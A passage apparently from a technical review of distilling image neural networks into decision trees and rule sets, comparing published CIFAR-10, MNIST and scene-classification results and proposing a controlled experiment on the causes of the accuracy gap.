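Boosting also increases the number of different outputs a model can produce. Rambhatla and colleagues prove that the sum of two trees with *P* leaves each can have *P* × *P* different outputs, while a single tree with 2*P* leaves has only 2*P*. For two trees of 64 leaves, that is 4,096 outputs instead of 128. The additional outputs could account for some of the boosted trees' advantage, but they can't explain why the single tree became worse on test images as it grew.

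Neural networks gave the opposite result. A single large network usually did better on test images than a boosted series of small networks with the same total number of weights. Larger networks overfit much less, so boosting helps them less.

Rambhatla and colleagues plot their tree accuracies without listing them, but the pixel experiments of Bertsimas and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much overfitting contributes to the accuracy gap. Their boosted trees scored 55% on CIFAR-10, compared with 30% for a single axis-aligned tree and 99.5% for the best network. If the entire 25-point gain from boosting came from reduced overfitting, overfitting would explain a little over a third of the gap between the single tree and the network. The true share could be smaller, because boosting also widens the range of possible outputs, or larger, because boosted trees may still overfit somewhat.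 Boosted trees are known for resisting overfitting, yet they still score 44 points below the network.

### The soft decision tree of Frosst and Hinton

To reduce overfitting, Frosst and Hinton proposed training a tree to reproduce a network's outputs without trying to copy how the network computes them. It had to be a soft decision tree so that gradient descent could train it on the network's probabilities.

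Each inner node has a list of weights **w**, with one weight per pixel, and a constant *b*. For an image **x**, the probability of taking the right branch is

*p* = σ(*β*(**w** · **x** + *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A larger *β* pushes the node's branch probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If **w** · **x** + *b* equals 1, the probability is 0.73 with *β* = 1 and 0.99 with *β* = 5. Multiplying the branch probabilities along a path gives the probability *P* of reaching the leaf at its end.

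Each leaf holds one probability for every class:

*Q*(*k*) = e^(*φ*(*k*)) / Σ e^(*φ*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all classes *j* and training adjusts the numbers *φ*. These probabilities are the same for every image that reaches the leaf. The soft trees of Bertsimas and colleagues, by contrast, have a linear classifier in each leaf.

Frosst and Hinton label an image using only the leaf with the highest path probability, so the explanation is the list of filters along one path. Averaging over all leaves gives slightly better accuracy but adds every filter in the tree to the explanation. The filters can be informative. In a tree of depth four trained on MNIST, one of the lowest nodes separates 3s from 8s by checking the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

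#### Training the tree

The loss compares each leaf's probabilities with the target probabilities *T* and weights the result by the leaf's path probability:

loss = −Σ *P*(leaf) × Σ *T*(*k*) log *Q*(*k*),

where the outer sum runs over the leaves and the inner sum over the classes. The paper's printed formula takes another logarithm of the whole sum, but that sum is never positive, so the version here follows the description in words.

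Suppose an image of a 3 reaches leaf A with probability 0.8 and leaf B with probability 0.2. Leaf A gives "3" a probability of 0.9, and leaf B gives it 0.1. The loss is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54. If training changes the filter so that the image reaches leaf A with probability 0.95, the loss falls to 0.22. Gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves at once. Frosst and Hinton fix the size of the tree in advance.

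Without a further term in the loss, some nodes got stuck sending almost every image the same way. The sigmoid function σ is nearly flat at probabilities close to 0 or 1, so these nodes received almost no training signal. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for unbalanced splits. For each node, they calculate *α*, the average probability of taking the right branch, weighted by each image's probability of reaching the node. The penalty is

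−*λ* × (0.5 log *α* + 0.5 log(1 − *α*)),

where *λ* sets its strength. Leaving out *λ*, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 if 99% of the weight goes one way.

An even split makes less sense near the bottom of the tree, where a node may have only two classes to separate, in unequal numbers. Frosst and Hinton therefore halved the strength of the penalty with each level of depth. In a training batch of 128 images, each node at depth seven receives only one image on average, too few to estimate *α*, so they averaged *α* over many batches, using more batches for deeper nodes. Both changes improved test accuracy considerably.

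#### Why a teacher might help

Frosst and Hinton describe two ways a teacher could make up for a lack of data. It could label additional images, either real unlabeled ones or artificial ones from a generative model. It could also provide more informative targets for the existing images through distillation. A true label only identifies an image as a dog, while a teacher might give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, which indicates that the image somewhat resembles a cat. With ten classes, a leaf with 49 images then learns from 490 probabilities instead of 49 labels.

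Their experiments tested only distillation. On MNIST, a soft tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45% accuracy when they trained it on the true labels, while a convolutional network reached 99.21%. The same kind of tree reached 96.76% when they trained it on targets that combined the true labels with the network's predictions. Distillation therefore closed 2.31 points of the 4.76-point gap, or 49%.

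Distillation helped less on the Letter Recognition data. It raised the accuracy of a depth-nine tree from 78.0% to 81.0%, closing 17% of the gap to its teacher, a group of networks that reached 95.9%. The inequality between accuracy and fidelity implies that the distilled tree matched its teacher on 77% to 85% of the letters, compared with 96% to 98% of MNIST images.

### Distillation into ordinary trees

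Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, used distillation to train ordinary axis-aligned trees. They recorded the raw score the network gives each class before converting it into a probability. This preserves differences between unlikely classes, whose probabilities are all close to zero. They then fitted a regression tree, which predicts numbers instead of labels, choosing splits that kept the scores in each branch as close as possible to their average. Each leaf outputs the average score for each class across its training images, and the tree predicts the class with the highest average.

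The table compares their results with those of Frosst and Hinton. The Connect-4 dataset contains positions from a board game, and the model must predict who wins. Accuracies are percentages, and "gap closed" is the gain from distillation divided by the original distance to the teacher.

| Task and tree | True labels | Distilled | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, soft tree, depth 8 | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 | 49% |
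| Letter, soft tree, depth 9 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 | 17% |
| MNIST, ordinary tree, depth 10 | 84.50 | 86.55 | 99.25 | 14% |
| MNIST, ordinary tree, no depth limit | 87.4 | 88.28 | 99.25 | 7% |
| Connect-4, ordinary tree, depth 10 | 70.44 | 73.42 | 86.62 | 18% |

Distillation gives the tree better training targets but keeps the same inputs, number of leaves and kind of split, so the points it adds come from learning better rules of the same form. About half of the soft tree's gap on MNIST therefore came from how well the tree learned rather than from what it could express. The other half may come from the tree's limited form or from a shortage of data that better targets did not overcome.

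On MNIST, distillation closes much less of the gap for ordinary trees than for the soft tree. The soft tree computes a weighted sum of all pixels at every node, so it probably has more unused capacity that the teacher's information can help it use. Liu and colleagues conclude that the result still depends largely on the tree's own ability to generalise.

On CIFAR-10, a strong network usually gives almost all of the probability to the correct class for images it was trained on, so using its predictions as targets may add little to the true labels. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) uses cross-validation to calculate targets for ordinary trees. It repeatedly trains teacher networks on part of the data, uses them to label the images left out, and averages the predictions for each image. These targets should reflect more of the teachers' uncertainty, but a tree trained on them imitates an average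 of several networks, so it is no longer a surrogate for a single network.

### Trepan and artificial inputs

When Trepan has too few examples, it uses the teacher network to label new ones. Craven (1996) designed it this way in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* because few examples reach the lower nodes of an ordinary tree, which leaves little data for choosing tests and labels there. A surrogate can have as many labelled examples as it needs, because running the teacher on another input takes little compute.

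Trepan builds its tree as follows:

1. Label all training examples with the teacher's answers.
2. Choose the node where further splitting could improve fidelity most. This is the node with the highest value of *reach* × (1 − *fidelity*), where *reach* is the share of examples that arrive there and *fidelity* is the current agreement with the teacher among them.
3. Choose an M-of-N test for that node and create its branches.
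4. Count the training examples in each branch. If there are fewer than a set minimum, generate new inputs that would reach the branch and have the teacher label them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree reaches a size limit or needs no more splits.

If the minimum is 1,000, for example, a branch with 49 training examples receives 951 artificial ones. Trepan also uses artificial examples to decide when to stop splitting. If all examples at a node have the same label, it generates more until there are enough to establish with high confidence that nearly every possible input there would get that label. Craven's formula requires 52 examples with the same label for 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible inputs at the node would get it.

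The new inputs should resemble real data. Trepan draws each input value separately from the values that occur in the training set. For a numerical column, it in effect takes the value from a random training example and adds a little noise. The method ignores relations between columns, so a generated person could be 19 years old and have been married for 30 years. Craven reduces this problem by re-estimating the distribution of values at a lower node when the training examples that reach it differ significantly from those higher up. Trepan will then usually generate shorter marriages at a node that contains only people under 25.

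This correction helps little with photographs. A path of ten single-pixel tests restricts the range of at most ten of the 3,072 values, and Trepan draws the others independently. Even if every training image at a node showed a ship under a blue sky, each pixel in a new image could come from a different ship photograph, so the image would be coloured noise, perhaps bluer at the top. The teacher would still label it, but a tree that learns to match the teacher's labels on such noise can still disagree with the teacher on photographs of ships.

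Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, show that such agreement can be misleading even for a small table. They generated artificial clients for a network that predicts credit card defaults from 23 columns, then fitted an ordinary decision tree to the network's answers. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the artificial clients but on only 25.3% of the real ones. Its first split tested whether a past payment exceeded 373,000, which was true of only six of the 30,000 real clients. Nearly all the other real clients ended up in a single leaf, so most of the tree applied almost only to artificial clients.

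Trepan should do better than this, because it bases its artificial inputs on real training data. But a photograph has over a hundred times as many values as a client in that table, and the relations between neighbouring pixels make it recognisable.

### New photographs for a CIFAR-10 teacher

Real or realistic photographs would avoid the noise problem. Craven suggests using unlabelled real examples where they are plentiful, as do Frosst and Hinton. A CIFAR-10 teacher could in principle label more images from the larger collection from which the dataset was drawn.

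A balanced tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, so giving each leaf 1,000 images would take about a million photographs. Supplying one particular leaf with photographs is less efficient than supplying it with Trepan's independently drawn values, because only about one photograph in 1,024 reaches that leaf. A program would have to search for the photographs that do, or use a generative model that could produce such images.

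Altered copies of the training images are easier to obtain. Shifting a photograph by up to four pixels in each direction gives 9 × 9 = 81 positions, and mirroring doubles that to 162 versions. Doing this for the whole training set produces 8.1 million images, or about 7,900 per leaf. These copies could train a tree to ignore an object's exact position, but they still show only 50,000 different scenes, so a dog breed missing from the original photographs would still be missing.

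One way to test this view would be to have a CIFAR-10 teacher label increasing numbers of altered or generated photographs, train trees of the same size on each set, and measure their fidelity on untouched test images. If fidelity kept rising with the number of photographs, a shortage of data would be a major cause of the gap. If it soon levelled off, the inputs or the size of the tree would more likely be the limit. Neither Frosst and Hinton nor Liu and colleagues ran this experiment, and it does not appear to be a standard test for distilled trees, although someone may have tried it.

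### When a network's structure reveals a tree

Labelling more images uses only the teacher's outputs, but its hidden units may also contain useful information. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asks when access to the network itself makes a decision tree easier to find. He calls the task PAC-distillation (for "probably approximately correct"). An algorithm receives a trained network and random inputs. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it must produce a simpler model that disagrees with the network on at most a share *ε* of all inputs, which means its fidelity is at least 1 − *ε*.

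His main result for trees concerns networks that compute the same function as some small tree, although this isn't apparent from their weights. All inputs are yes-or-no values. Every path from the root to a node corresponds to a combination of conditions, such as "input 3 is yes and input 8 is no".

The result requires what Boix-Adserà calls the linear representation hypothesis. For every such combination, there must be a weighted sum of the network's hidden activations that equals 1 when all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The weights must also stay below a certain size. If this is true, the following method finds the tree:

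1. Start with all single conditions. With 100 inputs, there are 200 of them.
2. For each one, train a linear probe, which tries to predict from a weighted sum of the hidden activations whether the condition holds. Keep the conditions for which this works.
3. Extend every remaining candidate by one more condition, test the new combinations in the same way, and continue up to the depth of the tree.
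4. Build the tree with the highest fidelity from the combinations that remain.

The probes can find conditions that an ordinary tree-growing program misses. In the earlier edge example, nothing leads a greedy program to start with pixel A or B, but the probes will identify both if the network's hidden units represent them and not the other pixels.

Each probe also trains on inputs from the whole dataset, not only those that reach one node. This reduces data fragmentation but does not remove it. In a balanced tree, each additional condition halves the share of inputs that satisfy all the conditions, so the probes for deeper nodes must be more precise.

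Boix-Adserà proves that the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the tree, the size of the probe weights and 2^*r*, where *r* is the tree's depth. This means that the time grows as a fixed power of these quantities. For uniformly random inputs, the dependence on 2^*r* disappears. The best guarantee he cites for learning a tree from labelled random examples grows roughly as *d*^(log *s*) for *d* inputs and a tree of size *s*, so the exponent increases with the size of the tree.

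The method worked in a small experiment. Boix-Adserà created random trees of depth two to five on 100 yes-or-no inputs, trained a network to imitate each one, and tried to recover the tree from the network. At depth five, the recovered trees were correct on 97% to 100% of inputs. This took about 539,000 probes, or 0.02% of the roughly 2.5 billion possible combinations. But these networks had learned from trees, so the experiment does not show whether a network trained on photographs would meet the requirements.

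Boix-Adserà also proves that when distillation can reach any desired fidelity, the number of inputs it needs grows only as log(1/*δ*) / *ε*, however large the networks and trees are. For at most 5% disagreement (*ε* = 0.05) and a 1% chance of failure (*δ* = 0.01), this gives about 92 inputs, leaving out a constant factor. The result does not limit computing time, and a program might need an impossibly long search to find the tree.

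If no tree of the permitted size can match the network, the algorithm can only look for the closest one. Finding it may take far more inputs, and in some theoretical settings no finite number is enough. Boix-Adserà notes that networks do learn functions that no small tree can express. His method could find a small tree that matches a CIFAR-10 network if its assumption held, but the theory does not establish that such a tree exists.

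## How much each cause contributes

Researchers can narrow down what causes the accuracy gap by changing one part of a surrogate and keeping the rest the same, because each of the three explanations predicts a different result.

| Change | If pixels are the main problem | If readable rules are too few and too shallow | If each rule sees too few images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better inputs | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
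| More rules, or rules in layers | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain, or a loss from overfitting |
| More images labelled by the teacher | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |

The predictions differ this clearly only if one cause dominates. Better inputs let a tree separate the classes with fewer rules, each covering more images, so a gain from better inputs could come partly from reducing the other two problems.

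### The published scores as a series

The first four scores below come from Bertsimas and colleagues and the last two from Wan and colleagues. All are test accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain in points | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single axis-aligned tree on pixels | 30.46% | | |
| Random forest on pixels | 43.03% | 12.6 | Many trees vote |
| Soft tree with oblique splits | 53.29% | 10.3 | One tree again, but every split and leaf uses weighted sums of all pixels |
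| Soft tree with convolutional splits | 68.64% | 15.4 | Each split slides a filter across the image |
| Ordinary tree on ResNet18 features | 93.97% | 25.3 | A trained network supplies the inputs, and the splits are axis-aligned again |
| ResNet18 | 94.97% | 1.0 | The network's own final layer replaces the tree |

Changes to the trees, with pixels still as inputs, account for 38 of the 64.5 points between the first row and the last, and the switch to learned features accounts for another 25. By this count, the form of the model matters more than its inputs.

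Changing the inputs before the splits gives the opposite answer from the same scores. Moving from the pixel tree to the ordinary tree on ResNet18 features changes the inputs but keeps the axis-aligned splits, and it gains 63.5 points, or 98% of the gap. The gains from better splits and better inputs overlap. Each gain therefore depends on whether the model already has the other improvement, so no single percentage for each cause is correct in every order.

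The distinction between changing the inputs and changing the rules is also partly a matter of definition. A convolutional split applies its filter inside the tree. If a separate program applied the same filter first and passed the results to the tree, the computation would be identical, but the filter would count as part of the inputs. Wan and colleagues cite an extreme case, the Deep Decision Network, which has an entire neural network at each node of a tree and scores 90.32% on CIFAR-10.

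The series is not a controlled experiment, for several reasons:

- The step from the forest to the oblique soft tree changes the number of trees, the splits, the leaves and the training method all at once.
- The two papers trained their models differently. The training settings that Bertsimas and colleagues list do not include augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Wan and colleagues mostly used the default settings of a public CIFAR-10 training program, which normally shifts and mirrors the images at random.
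- ResNet18 learned its features from the true labels of the training images, so the tree on those features benefits from a great deal of earlier learning.
- The scores measure accuracy on the true labels, not fidelity to one teacher.

The difference in augmentation alone could be worth many points, as experiments with ordinary neural networks show.

### Students without convolution

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network with only fully connected layers and no convolution, contains no rules and does not have to be human-readable. If rules were the only cause of the accuracy loss, an MLP should do well on pixels.

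In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) tested whether shallow or non-convolutional networks could imitate an accurate CIFAR-10 teacher network. They concluded that depth and convolution are both needed.

Urban and colleagues used an ensemble of 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, as the teacher. The ensemble averaged the networks' raw class scores and reached 93.8% test accuracy. To train the students, the researchers randomly mirrored, cropped, rescaled and shifted the colours of 40,000 training images, making 160 versions of each, or about 6.4 million in all. They recorded the teacher's scores for every version and trained each student to reproduce them.

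All students saw the same images in the same order. An automatic search tuned the settings for every type and size of student to reduce the risk that a student failed only because of poor training. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three of the four sizes, where size is the number of trainable weights.

| Student | 1 million | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1 hidden layer | 65.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
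| Plain, 2 hidden layers | 66.2 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| Plain, 5 hidden layers | 66.4 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The best plain student is almost 20 points less accurate than its teacher. The inequality between accuracy and fidelity implies that it matches the teacher on between 68% and 81% of test images. A surrogate made of readable rules that takes the same pixels as inputs would probably do no better.

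The table also gives a fairer comparison of convolution and depth than the series of tree scores, because the teacher, the images and the number of weights stay the same. The student with one convolutional layer also has a fully connected hidden layer, so it is closest to the plain student with two hidden layers. At the largest size, replacing one of those two layers with convolution and pooling adds 13.4 points, and three more convolutional layers add another 4.9. Extra depth without convolution does not help at the larger sizes, where plain students with five hidden layers do worse than those with two.

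Depth therefore matters mainly when the network has filters. This suggests that stacking rules in layers would do little to improve a rule-based surrogate's accuracy if every rule still tested pixels in fixed positions.

Distillation helped the least suitable student designs most. At 10 million weights, the student with one convolutional layer gained 2.7 points over the same design trained on true labels, compared with 0.8 for the student with four. The best plain student with one hidden layer beat earlier published results for such networks by about 6 points, although better tuning may account for some of that. These gains are similar to those from distilling networks into trees on easier tasks, and most of the accuracy gap remains.

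The 6.4 million training images were all copies of the same 40,000 scenes. An earlier study, *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), also used unlabelled photographs from the larger collection behind CIFAR-10 and had an ensemble of convolutional networks label them. In its preliminary experiments, plain networks still did poorly at any depth, so its main CIFAR-10 student had one convolutional layer. That student reached 85.8% accuracy with 70 million weights, while the ensemble reached 89%.

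### More photographs instead of convolution

*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) tested plain networks with much more data. A plain network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it can learn the layout of images only from its training data. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect how well it learns, but would make a convolutional network do much worse.

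They first trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The range in each row covers two designs, a standard plain network and one with wider blocks and shortcut connections between layers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain networks, no augmentation, 100 passes through the data | 54.2–58.1% |
| Plain networks, augmentation, 5,000 passes | 72.3–75.4% |
| ResNet18, augmentation | 93.2% |

Data augmentation and longer training add 17 to 18 points of accuracy, but the plain networks remain at least about 18 points below ResNet18. The best of them is within about a point of the best plain student network that Urban and colleagues trained with a teacher, so two quite different training methods reached almost the same limit.

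Bachmann and colleagues then trained the network with shortcut connections on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 12 million labelled images in 11,000 classes, before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. A network with six blocks reached 91.5% accuracy, and one with twelve reached 94.2%. Averaging the larger network's predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised this to 95.5%. Enough data can therefore make up for the lack of built-in convolution, at least in a network with 124 million weights.

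Augmentation was essential even with 12 million images. Without it, the six-block network reached only 69.9% accuracy, less than a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of how much data a model has. Training on shifted copies teaches a plain network to recognize an object when it moves, an ability largely built into convolutional networks. Bachmann and colleagues found that augmentation also made the learned weights more local, so that each unit responded to a smaller part of the image.

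More data brings diminishing returns. On the related CIFAR-100 dataset, Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the part of the error that more data can remove falls roughly as the number of pictures to the power −0.35. Ten times as many pictures would then cut that part by about 55%. The error fell much faster with the number of weights, so the amount of data limited accuracy more than the number of weights did.

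These results suggest that a shortage of images matters, but they don't carry over directly to rules. The extra images had human labels for thousands of classes, which are more detailed than a CIFAR-10 teacher's ten scores. A plain network also doesn't have to divide the images among branches, as a tree does.

### Learning local filters from pixels

A plain network can come closer to a convolutional one in accuracy without extra photographs. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), a plain network trained with a method that pushes many weights to zero reached 85.19% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points more than the best plain networks described above. The remaining weights in its first layer formed small local filters, although the design didn't require this.

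The same study compares this network with two others that differ in the first layer. The one with local filters that do not share weights between positions scored 85.86%, and the one with convolution scored 87.05%. Sharing weights therefore added only 1.2 points, which weakens the argument that CIFAR-10 rules fail mainly because they must repeat a pattern for every position. Restricting each filter to a small area seems to matter more. Sharing weights may add little because CIFAR-10 objects are usually centred, as Bachmann and colleagues point out, so the same parts often appear in similar places.

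*Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) supports the importance of the first layer. It blends some of a plain network's weights with those of a convolutional model. Blending weights only in a wide first layer raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.8% to 73.7%. Spreading the same number of blended weights over six layers raised it only from 56.4% to 60.3%.

Pixels are hard to use directly in a final decision, without intermediate steps that combine them into something more informative. Models that have such steps can work well from pixels. A ResNet starts from pixels, and *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) reports that a transformer, a network that lets all parts of its input exchange information, classified images well when given each pixel separately.

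Network design still affects results in recent work. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) trained three networks of about 11 million weights each on CIFAR-10 images without labels, then measured how well a linear classifier could use their features. ResNet-18 did best, a transformer working on 4 by 4 pixel patches came second, and a plain network came last, whichever kinds of augmentation were used. The plain network did about as well with cropping alone as with all the augmentations together, so it seems unable to benefit from some of the variety the others add.

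### The part of the gap that is not about rules

The plain networks show roughly how much of the gap would remain if the surrogate did not have to use rules. Using only CIFAR-10 images, the best ones reach between 74% and 85% accuracy, depending on the training method. That is 10 to 21 points below the ResNet18 of Wan and colleagues, or between a sixth and a third of the 64.5-point gap between that ResNet18 and the single pixel tree.

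The comparison is closer when neither model is trained with augmentation. A plain network scores 54% to 58%, and the soft tree with oblique splits scores 53%. Both compute weighted sums of pixels, and the tree structure lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. Plain networks therefore share most of the oblique tree's accuracy gap to ResNet18.

Logic gates give a similar result. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* compares its largest network, which has no sliding filters, with a plain network of one million weights distilled from a teacher network. The plain network is only 3.7 points more accurate, even with the teacher's help and 64% more memory. Yes-or-no operations therefore lose little accuracy in this comparison.

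One rough division of the 64.5 points follows from these results:

1. About 23 points separate the axis-aligned tree from the oblique soft tree. They reflect the limits of single-pixel tests, the simpler leaves and the greedy way the tree learns.
2. About 18 points might come from augmentation and longer training, if an oblique tree benefited as much as a plain network does. None of the tree experiments above tests this.
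3. The remaining 24 points or so would come from local filters and the layers that build on them.

This division treats better inputs as the last improvement. If they came first, they would account for nearly all of the gap, as the jump from the pixel tree to the tree on ResNet18 features shows. But that jump also includes the effects of the other two improvements, because ResNet18 combines pixels, trains with augmentation and builds its filters before the tree receives its inputs. The result shows that a tree can easily score well once a network has done this work, but not which part of the work the tree could not have done itself.

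### An experiment with one teacher

A controlled experiment would use one CIFAR-10 teacher and vary the inputs, the form of the rules and the number of images independently. None of the studies above does this. A reasonable version could use the following options:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Pixels; counts of common small patches; features from a middle layer of the teacher; features from its last hidden layer |
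| Form of the rules | Axis-aligned tree; oblique tree with at most ten weights per split; layered rules |
| Images labelled by the teacher | 50,000; 500,000; 5 million |

Sliding filters count as inputs in this design, so the rules can use the filters' outputs but can't contain filters of their own. The options form 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, so running each one five times would require 180 surrogates.

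Every surrogate should have the same number of rules, for example 100 with at most five conditions each. Otherwise a surrogate could gain fidelity just by having more rules. A second round with 10,000 rules would show how much the size limit matters. With 50,000 images, each rule covers an average of 500 images in the first round and five in the second.

The main result would be fidelity on the 10,000 original test images, without using the teacher's answer for images that match no rule. At a fidelity of 50%, the standard error from the choice of test images is 0.5 points, so differences of about one point could be due to chance.

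The surrogates should learn from photographs that the teacher has not trained on, because the teacher's features usually separate classes more cleanly in its training images than in new ones. These photographs should show new scenes. Altered copies should be tested separately, because Bachmann and colleagues found that the two kinds of data have different effects.

Several results would help to decide between the explanations:

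- **Pixels are the main problem.** With 100 axis-aligned rules and 50,000 images, features from the middle layer raise fidelity by tens of points. With pixels, neither more images nor layered rules achieve much.
- **Readable rules are too few and too shallow.** Even with middle-layer features and 5 million images, 100 flat rules match the teacher poorly, while 10,000 rules or layered rules do much better.
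- **Each rule sees too few images.** With pixels and 10,000 rules, fidelity keeps rising as the number of images grows, and the difference between fidelity on training and test images shrinks. The gain is smaller with 100 rules, which already had plenty of images each.

Changing two factors together would show how far the causes overlap. For example, fidelity might be 30% at first, 70% with better inputs alone and 45% with more images alone. If the two gains were independent, making both changes would give 85%. A result of 72% would mean better inputs had already solved most of the data problem, while 95% would mean each improvement makes the other more useful.

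A plain network should also learn from the teacher in each of the 12 combinations of inputs and images. If it reaches high fidelity and the rule-based model does not, the rules are the obstacle. If neither does, the cause is the inputs or the data.

Published scores already suggest the results at both ends of the input scale, so results from the middle layers would be more informative. On handwritten digits, a tree became accurate several layers before it became short, and the experiment would show whether this also happens on photographs.

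If adding rules does not improve accuracy, the training method may be failing to use them, so this result alone does not show a limit on what rules can express. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* describes such a case on CIFAR-10. Accuracy levelled off as the first layer of a convolutional logic gate network grew from 128 to 512 different gate trees. The study compared the trees in pairs, gate by gate, counting the input combinations for which the two gates gave different outputs. The average difference fell from 3.05 to 1.86, so the wider network contained many near-copies. When the network instead learned several groups of trees and chose one group for each image, the trees became more varied and accuracy improved.

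## Whether rules can explain a whole image network

A rule-based surrogate must match a network's predictions closely and be short and clear enough to read if it is to explain the network. Researchers disagree about whether rules can meet both requirements for an image network. Some doubt it, some write rules about learned features instead of pixels, and others would replace the network with a readable model.

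### The argument that it is infeasible

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. People can read and check only a limited number of rules.
2. A global explanation has to agree with the network on nearly all images.
3. No rule set of readable size agrees that often with an accurate image network.

If all three are true, every global rule explanation of such a network is either unfaithful or too long to read. Odense and d'Avila Garcez came close to this conclusion, judging that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's inner workings.

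The first premise is hard to deny, although nobody has established an exact limit. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) cites experiments in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. At one minute per rule, 100 rules take less than two hours to read, but the 22,233 rules that Boutay and colleagues extracted for CIFAR-10 would take about 46 eight-hour days. A program can find the rule that applies to one photograph, so a long list is less of a problem for someone checking a single prediction, but that person still gets no overview of the network.

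The second premise depends on what the explanation is for, since some uses need much less agreement than others.

The third premise is the weakest. Townsend and colleagues call the trade-off between fidelity and explainability a common observation, but for photographs most of the evidence concerns rules about pixels or small patches. Trees that use the network's learned features do far better. Hada and colleagues trained a 39-node tree for 16 ImageNet classes and a smaller one with one leaf per class. The smaller tree was 90.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the network, so the two agree on at least 84% of test images. Its 16 rules are few enough to read, but their conditions are harder to understand because the tree's 15 splits use 408 different features, or at least 27 per split on average.

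The size of a rule set also depends on the program that searches for it. On MAGIC, a table of telescope measurements, ECLAIRE needed 392 rules to reach 87.4% fidelity. CGXPLAIN, the method of Hemker and colleagues, reached 91.5% with about seven, because it looks for the rule set that best balances errors against the number of rules and conditions. A published rule count is therefore an upper limit on how many rules a network needs. Nobody has shown a similar reduction for photographs, and the results for pixel rules on CIFAR-10 are so poor that better search alone seems unlikely to improve them enough. The premise needs separate evidence for rules about learned features.

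### Rules about filters

In networks trained to recognise scenes, many filters in the last convolutional layer respond to objects such as beds or trees. Rules about these filters could be short and understandable.

#### ERIC

ERIC, the method of Townsend and colleagues, reduces each filter's response to "on" or "off" and trains decision trees on these states. The simplest version uses one tree to predict the network's label directly from the filters of a single layer. The tree stops splitting when a branch would receive less than 1% of the images at the node above. Townsend and colleagues then look at the ten training images that most activate each filter in the rules and name the filter after what those images have in common.

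Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on road scenes from Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. They used five classes (desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street) and trained a separate VGG16 network for each of the ten possible sets of three classes. The best results came from the last convolutional layer and trees of depth five. With these settings, the rules used only 33 to 56 of the layer's 512 filters.

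Each set of classes took 25 to 36 rules with about five conditions each. The rules were on average 9.5 points less accurate than the network on test images, but the gap varied widely. The network scored 81.5% and the rules 81.4% on desert road, forest road and highway, compared with 90.9% and 69.6% on driveway, forest road and street. Even the nearly equal scores don't prove that the rules match the network, because the inequality between accuracy and fidelity allows any fidelity from 63% to 99.9% in that case.

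One of the rules, with filter names filled in, is "IF crowd AND NOT grass THEN street". It works for a network trained only on images of streets, forest roads and desert roads, but it would be a poor rule in general. Another rule assigns "desert road" to images with grass but no tree trunks, tree tops or other trees. When the network misclassified a forest road with few trees as a desert road, this rule gave the same wrong label, which suggests a reason for the error.

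Townsend and colleagues extended the rules step by step from the thirteenth convolutional layer back to the eighth. As they added layers, accuracy fell and the rule set grew exponentially.

#### NeSyFOLD

NeSyFOLD follows the same plan but changes the threshold, the rule learner and the naming:

1. Measure each filter's response to every training image by the square root of the sum of its squared outputs.
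2. Count the filter as "on" if the response exceeds 0.6 times its mean plus 0.7 times its standard deviation over the training images.
3. Give the resulting table of zeros and ones to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns an ordered list of rules with exceptions. It first finds conditions that cover many images of one class and few others. It then learns exceptions for the remaining errors in the same way, with the roles of the two groups reversed.
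4. Take the ten images that activate a filter most, and keep only the areas where the filter responds. Measure how much of those areas each kind of object fills, using images in which people have marked every object.
5. Name the filter after the object with the highest score and any others within a set margin of it.

If a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets, door". A finished rule might be "IF bathtub AND NOT bed THEN bathroom, unless exception 1 applies".

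Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on scenes from the Places collection and on 43 kinds of German traffic sign, using a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a method that makes a few filters respond strongly to each class and weakens the rest. The table gives the network's accuracy and the rules' fidelity in percent, with the total number of conditions in the rules in brackets. The ERIC results come from its developers' papers, which give no fidelity for two of the datasets.

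| Classes | Network accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
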